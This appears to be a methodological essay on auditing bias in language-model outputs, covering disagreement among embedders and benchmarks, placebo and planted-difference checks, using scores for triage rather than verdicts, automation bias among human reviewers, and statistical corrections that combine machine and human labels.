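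In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 standard tests and compared how the tests ranked them. One test's rankings for gender bias and race bias agreed more closely than two different tests' rankings for gender bias did. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias.

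Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement need not mean a bad test, because "bias" can cover several different things. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that there is no accepted measure against which to check a test, but says that measures of the same bias should still correlate at least weakly.

### Tests that do not rely on agreement

A researcher can learn more from a different kind of instrument than from a fourth embedder. In the homogeneity dispute, for instance, one check counted GPT-4's one-word answers, which did not require embeddings. The new instrument should lack the suspected flaw. If the worry is repeated names, they would also affect a count of shared letters, but a person listing each subject's job, family and achievements can ignore the names.

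**Texts with a known answer** show whether an instrument can find a real difference. The researcher takes two sets of 50 equally varied biographies and replaces 20 in the second set with paraphrases of a single life story. This makes the second set more homogeneous, and a usable embedder's scores should reflect that. Replacing only 5 or 10 biographies shows how small a difference the embedder can detect. An embedder that misses even the largest planted difference cannot be used to judge whether the language model's biographies are equally varied.

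A placebo is a version of the data that should show no effect. It must keep the suspected cause of error and remove what the researcher wants to measure, as the length-only placebo did on Reddit. To test for an effect of names, the researcher could keep the name in each biography but replace the rest with a randomly chosen life story from the combined collection. Any systematic gap that remains comes from the names. If three embedders agree on a gap of 0.07 in the real texts and all show 0.05 in the placebo, names account for most of the gap they agree on.

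Shuffling the group labels is not enough, because it tests only whether chance could have produced the gap. It also breaks the link between the groups and their names, so an embedder that reacts strongly to names would still pass the test.

Each placebo test checks for only one suspected cause, and planted differences are usually cruder than real ones. But both kinds of test can expose an error that every embedder shares, which comparing the embedders with one another cannot do.

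### What a second embedder is good for

Repeating a measurement is still worthwhile and takes little effort. Schupbach gives a more modest account of why it helps, which is that each new method can rule out a rival explanation. His *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* traces the idea to earlier work on evidence that eliminates competing hypotheses. For example, Brown's experiment with minerals ruled out a life force as the cause of the pollen's movement, even though both experiments used water.

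On this view, the value of a second embedder depends on which explanation it rules out. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used an embedder from the Qwen family to map the topics that four families of models write about when given little direction. Since Qwen models were among those tested, the embedder might have shaped the map. An embedder from Nvidia produced much the same map, with DeepSeek's texts concentrated on religion and GPT-OSS's on science and technology. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of the first embedder explains the results, but a flaw shared by both embedders still could.

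Disagreement between instruments is often more informative than agreement, because it shows that a result depends on the instrument, whether or not the instruments' errors are correlated. Closely related embedders rarely disagree by much, so a clear disagreement between them is a particularly strong warning.

### Reading a split result

In the earlier example, embedders X and Y made group B's biographies look more alike, by 0.70 and 0.75 standard deviations, while Z made them look slightly more varied. A researcher who expected bias could report X, mention Y as confirmation and describe Z as outdated, while one who expected no bias could find equally good reasons to prefer Z. Both might believe their reasons, so the choice of embedder should not depend on the results.

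A majority vote doesn't solve the problem of shared bias. If two of three instruments come from the same base model, their votes are closer to one independent vote than two. Voting can also overrule the most accurate instrument. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

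It is better to choose a main embedder and the others that will serve as checks before seeing the results, and to report the results from all of them. A broader version of this approach, called a *multiverse analysis*, repeats a study under every defensible combination of choices. *BiAxisBias* (2026) draws on the idea to test bias scores under varied prompts and answer formats. A multiverse analysis can still mislead if it uses nine closely related embedders and only one unrelated to them, because agreement among "nine out of ten analyses" is then much weaker evidence than it sounds.

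Choosing the largest gap after seeing the results exaggerates the finding even if every embedder is sound. With three embedders and a true gap of zero, the largest gap in the expected direction averages 0.85 standard errors if their chance errors are independent, and 0.38 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Gröger and colleagues' correction for reporting the best-matching layers works here too. The researcher shuffles the group labels, computes the gap with every embedder, keeps only the largest, and repeats this a thousand times. The largest gap in the real data should exceed at least 95% of the largest gaps from the shuffled data. This corrects for choosing the largest gap, but not for a bias that the embedders share.

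The researcher should next find out why the embedders differ. If the placebo for names gives a large gap with X and Y but none with Z, and removing the names from the real texts eliminates the gap that X and Y show there, the researcher has a reason to prefer Z that doesn't depend on which answer is welcome. The researcher should then confirm this explanation on new biographies, since an explanation found by searching one set of texts may fit only that set. If Z instead misses a planted difference that X and Y detect, the case for Z is much weaker.

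Sometimes the tests don't settle the disagreement, perhaps because X and Y respond to wording and Z to events. Researchers should then report that group B's biographies look more alike with two embedders and slightly less alike with the third. They should give all three numbers rather than the average of 0.42, which doesn't describe any of them.

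## Human review and the use of scores as triage

When embedders X, Y and Z give different results for the biographies, people can settle some of the differences by reading the texts. They can't read everything closely, but they can use scores to choose where to start, which is called *triage*. In triage, a high score justifies only the time it takes someone to read the text. A *verdict* justifies much more, such as publishing a claim that a model is prejudiced or blocking its output, so an instrument that is accurate enough for triage can be much too inaccurate for a verdict.

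### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 texts, of which 2% are biased. A tool flags 80% of the biased texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged texts are biased, so 86% of the flags would be wrong if treated as verdicts. Biased texts are so rare that the tenth of harmless texts the tool flags far outnumber them. The tool is still useful for triage, because people who read only the flagged texts find 80% of the biased ones while reading about a ninth of the total.

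Counting flags can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose 5,000 of the texts are about group A and 5,000 about group B, with 100 biased texts in each group. The tool catches 80 in each, but it reacts to B's names and wrongly flags 12% of B's harmless texts, compared with 8% of A's. It then flags 668 texts about B and 472 about A, or 42% more for B. Reviewers who read all the flagged texts will find 80 biased ones in each group.

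### Reading texts that were not flagged

The 40 biased texts that the sentiment tool did not flag are unlikely to be typical of the 200. Sentiment tools tend to miss irony and prejudice worded as praise, so they will miss more of the biased texts about a group if the bias against that group is expressed politely. Suppose 80 of the biased texts are about group A and 120 are about group B, and all 40 missed texts are about group B. Reviewers who read only the flagged texts will find 80 biased texts about each group and wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups alike.

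Readers therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged texts. In a sample of 500, they should expect to find about two biased texts, but they will find none one time in ten. If they find none, a common rule of thumb lets them be 95% confident that the true share of biased texts among the unflagged ones is below 3/500, or 0.6%, which means the tool missed no more than about 53 texts.

Comparing scores from different instruments is a quicker way to find examples than random sampling. If a word list rates a biography as warm and a prompted language model rates it as demeaning, at least one of the ratings is probably wrong. A sentence such as "surprisingly articulate for someone from group B" could cause such a difference. After standardising the scores, the researcher can start with the texts where they differ most. The random sample is still needed because the instruments may all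 score the same text wrongly.

### Triage in hiring and peer review

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that picks out hiring decisions for people to review. It scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged group. If the decision changes, the program flags it. Barach treats a high bias score as a sign of possible bias, not proof of it.

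The main test, published in August, used US census data rather than real hiring decisions. Barach trained a simple classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a prediction of high income as an invitation to the next round. The program flagged 8.0% of the decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the applicant was rejected but would have advanced with the advantaged group's values.

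When Barach ranked all decisions by how much the score changed, the top 5% contained 55% of these harmed applicants. That is about 73 people in 733 decisions, so about nine out of ten of those decisions were not harmful in this sense. Finding 90% of the harmed applicants required reviewing 54% of all decisions.

Barach uses the same change of outcome to define harm and to trigger the flag, so reading only the flagged 8% would, by definition, have found every harmed applicant. The test therefore can't measure how much discrimination the program misses. Education and working hours, which the program leaves unchanged, also differ between the groups. After Barach corrected every flagged decision, women advanced at 45% of the men's rate, up from 8% but still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb.

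*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, June 2026) compares a triage score with decisions that people had made without it. A commercial system built on a language model scored 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which had rejected half of them. If one accepted and one rejected paper are chosen at random, the accepted one has the higher score about 82% of the time.

The conference had rejected 90% of the 59 papers with the lowest scores. Rejecting papers on the score alone would have excluded six that the conference accepted, including two it had selected for talks. If the score had been used for triage, those six would only have received a second look. The benefit also depends on the base rate. The conference normally rejects about 73% of papers, and at that rate 96% of the lowest-scoring group would be rejects. The improvement from 73% to 96% is much smaller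 than the improvement from 50% to 90% in this sample.

Georgantas considers a high score for a weak paper the dangerous error, because it gives nobody a reason to look again. Some of these papers were competently written but had flaws the system couldn't detect, partly because it can't, for example, rerun experiments. Politely worded prejudice poses the same problem for a bias tool. Georgantas owns the product, but fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and released the data and analysis code.

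### Criteria and readers

Reviewers need written criteria, with borderline examples, before they start. They can answer "Does the text imply that the person is unusual for their group?" from the text itself, but "Is this text biased?" is too vague. At least some reviewers should know the dialect and culture of the texts, since outsiders may mistake banter for anger or a reclaimed slur for abuse.

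Reviewers' criteria should cover content as well as tone. In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write answers for deliberately different people, such as a woman who had just graduated and a man with over ten years of work experience. They then tested whether several tools could identify which sets of answers were for different people. Measures based on regard, toxicity and sentiment were correct only about half the time. The answers were mostly neutral or positive, so they differed little in tone, and a reviewer told to look only for hostility would probably have missed the differences in content too.

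More than one person should read each text. Xu and colleagues did this to check similarity measures against human judgement. Professional annotators followed a written procedure to decide which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third, or whether they were equally close. Two people labelled each of the 383 cases, and a verifier reviewed disagreements. The embedding model Sentence-BERT matched the final labels 69% of the time, SentenceT5 75% and SimCSE 77%. Xu and colleagues' own method, which compares answers claim by claim, reached 80%.

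Dropping cases that were still in dispute after three rounds probably made all the measures look somewhat better than they would on ordinary texts. A bias review should keep such cases and report the disagreement. If two of three readers find a biography demeaning and the third belongs to a different community, the split may be more informative than a majority vote.

Where possible, reviewers shouldn't know which group a text is about. Masking names doesn't always work, because reviewers may need to know who is speaking to tell whether a slur is friendly. In such cases, they can judge the text twice, first with the names masked and then with the names restored, and record both answers.

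### Why readers should not see the score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Human reviewers with this bias may simply repeat the machine's scores.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's labelling, using 410 annotators who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination. When annotators did not see GPT-4's suggestions, their majority decisions included 40% of the labels it had suggested. When other annotators saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

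The suggestions saved no time, but they made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed the labelling results for the conversations. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

People may also adopt a machine's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates from CVs of similar quality. Without AI recommendations, they chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When simulated recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations they considered poor or unimportant.

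How much people defer to AI depends on the task and on who they are. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong figures. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments had no consistent effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

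Reviewers should give their own rating before they see any score, and "biased" and "not biased" should take equal effort to record. If only the "biased" answer requires a written explanation, some reviewers will avoid it. Reviewers who receive only flagged texts know that the tool flagged each one, even if the score is hidden, so the researcher should mix in unflagged texts and shuffle the order.

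It can be hard to tell whether an AI system influenced a human reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this problem in European law, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI to protect fundamental rights. Whether a decision is discriminatory often depends on context, so there may be no agreed answer to compare with the reviewer's. A researcher can test for influence without an agreed answer by showing the scores to a random half of the reviewers. If their labels differ from the other half's by more than chance would explain, the scores influenced them.

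### An audit that nearly misled its authors

The form of a question can affect results as much as the applicant's group can. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether five current models treat applicants differently by race or gender. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care, using applications that differed only in the name.

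They did not find it, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. But being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

When the audit's instructions were reworded, applicants with Black names scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than those with White names. Vohra and Ravikiran examined the applications and found that their own schedule had paired weaker ones with Black names. When they compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01. Anyone who accepted the first figure without this check would have reported a bias that came from the test materials.

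The answer format mattered too. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some comparisons by varying the candidates' qualifications, then asked the models what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, but they also gave that answer for 74% of comparisons with no demographic difference. When they answered in their own words, they identified 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, so the models apparently took the answer from the list.

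People may not respond as these models did, but the same precautions take little effort in a human review. Reviewers can describe a text in their own words before they choose from a list, and read the texts in different orders. Adding a few texts with known faults will show how many faults the reviewers miss. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of several sizes in their data and could reliably detect one of 0.25 but not one of 0.10.

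### Correcting a group's rate with human labels

Reading flagged texts shows which flags are right, but not how often each group's texts are biased. To estimate that, reviewers label a random sample from each group, whether or not the tool flagged the texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining these labels with the machine's. If 1 means biased and 0 means not biased, then:

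corrected rate = machine rate in all texts − average of (machine label − human label) in the sample

Suppose a tool labels 10,000 texts per group, and reviewers label another 500 per group that the tool has also labelled.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rate | 24% | 18% |
| Average excess over human labels | 5 points | 1 point |
| Corrected rate | 19% | 17% |

The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2. To see whether a 2-point gap could be due to chance, the researcher needs the variance of the difference between machine and human labels in each group. This variance is the share of texts on which the two labels disagree minus the square of the average excess. If the labels disagree on 15% of A's texts and 10% of B's, the variances are 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475 for A and 0.10 − 0.01² = 0.0999 for B.

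Dividing each variance by 500 and adding the results gives 0.00049, and chance variation in the machine rates adds about 0.00003. The square root of the total is 0.023, so the standard error of the gap is 2.3 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 6.5. The interval includes both zero and 6 points, so the study neither establishes a difference nor rules out one of 6 points. Without the correction, the 6-point gap would have looked conclusive, at ten times its standard error.

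The machine labels add little here. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the standard error would be 2.4 points, so the 20,000 machine labels reduce the error only as much as about 60 extra human labels per group would. With a more accurate tool that disagreed with the reviewers on 5% of texts in each group, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor machine labels make the result less precise but not invalid, as long as the tool was developed independently of the labelled sample. A researcher who adjusts a prompt until its labels match the reviewers' on those 500 texts can't then use the same texts to estimate the tool's errors. *PPI++* (2023) improves the method by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less useful, so the result is essentially never worse than with human labels alone.

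### Sampling flagged texts more heavily

A simple random sample contains few biased texts when they are rare. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, present a method called *design-based supervised learning*, which lets researchers sample some kinds of text more heavily. Every text must have a known, non-zero chance of being read. A text that nobody reads keeps its machine label, and one that a reviewer reads gets this value:

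machine label + (human label − machine label) / chance of being read

(The full method uses a prediction based on the machine label and other information about the text.)

In the example with 10,000 texts, suppose reviewers read all 1,140 flagged texts and a random 5% of the others, or 443. A harmless flagged text counts as 1 + (0 − 1)/1 = 0. A biased unflagged text counts as 0 + (1 − 0)/0.05 = 20, because it stands for 20 unflagged texts. The reviewers will find 160 biased texts among the flagged ones and, on average, two among the others, which gives the correct total of 160 + 2 × 20 = 200. Finding one or three instead of two would change the estimate to 180 or 220. If they read only flagged texts, no formula could account for the 40 biased texts that were missed.

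In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Corrections can cause researchers to miss real effects, however. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses using the models' labels. Even with the best of these models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Corrections such as Egami and colleagues' brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate was about 10%.

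### When the reviewers are biased

Human reviewers can share the instruments' biases. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of online moderation, notes that human moderators are not always neutral, and human readers made more mistakes about the emotions in men's texts than in women's. The correction formula can't remove such errors because it treats the human labels as correct. If reviewers wrongly call an extra 2% of group A's texts biased, their errors account for the whole difference between the corrected rates of 19% and 17%.

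Swapping the names in a text can test reviewers as well as instruments for bias, provided that each reviewer sees only one version. Recruiting reviewers from both groups and reporting their ratings separately can reveal other differences, but not a prejudice that all the reviewers share.

A corrected rate is best understood as an estimate of the rate these reviewers would have found if they had read every text. This is a weaker claim than "19% of the texts are biased", but its meaning is clear, and others can check it by reading a new sample using the same criteria.

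### What review costs

Schroeder and colleagues' unaided annotators took about 54 seconds per excerpt in the main experiment. At that speed, three readers for each of the 10,000 texts would need 450 hours in total. Three readers for each of the 1,140 flagged texts and 443 others would need 71 hours.

The number of human labels needed to compare groups depends on the size of the gap. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating it, and warns that researchers who treat machine labels as human labels will plan samples that are too small. With the tool in the worked example, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points requires about 580 human labels per group, while detecting a gap of 2 points would take thousands.

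A team with little money can still label 100 texts per group, which would take one reader about three hours. With rates near 18%, the standard error of the gap between groups would be about 5.4 points, so the team would usually detect a gap of 15 points but not one of 6 points.
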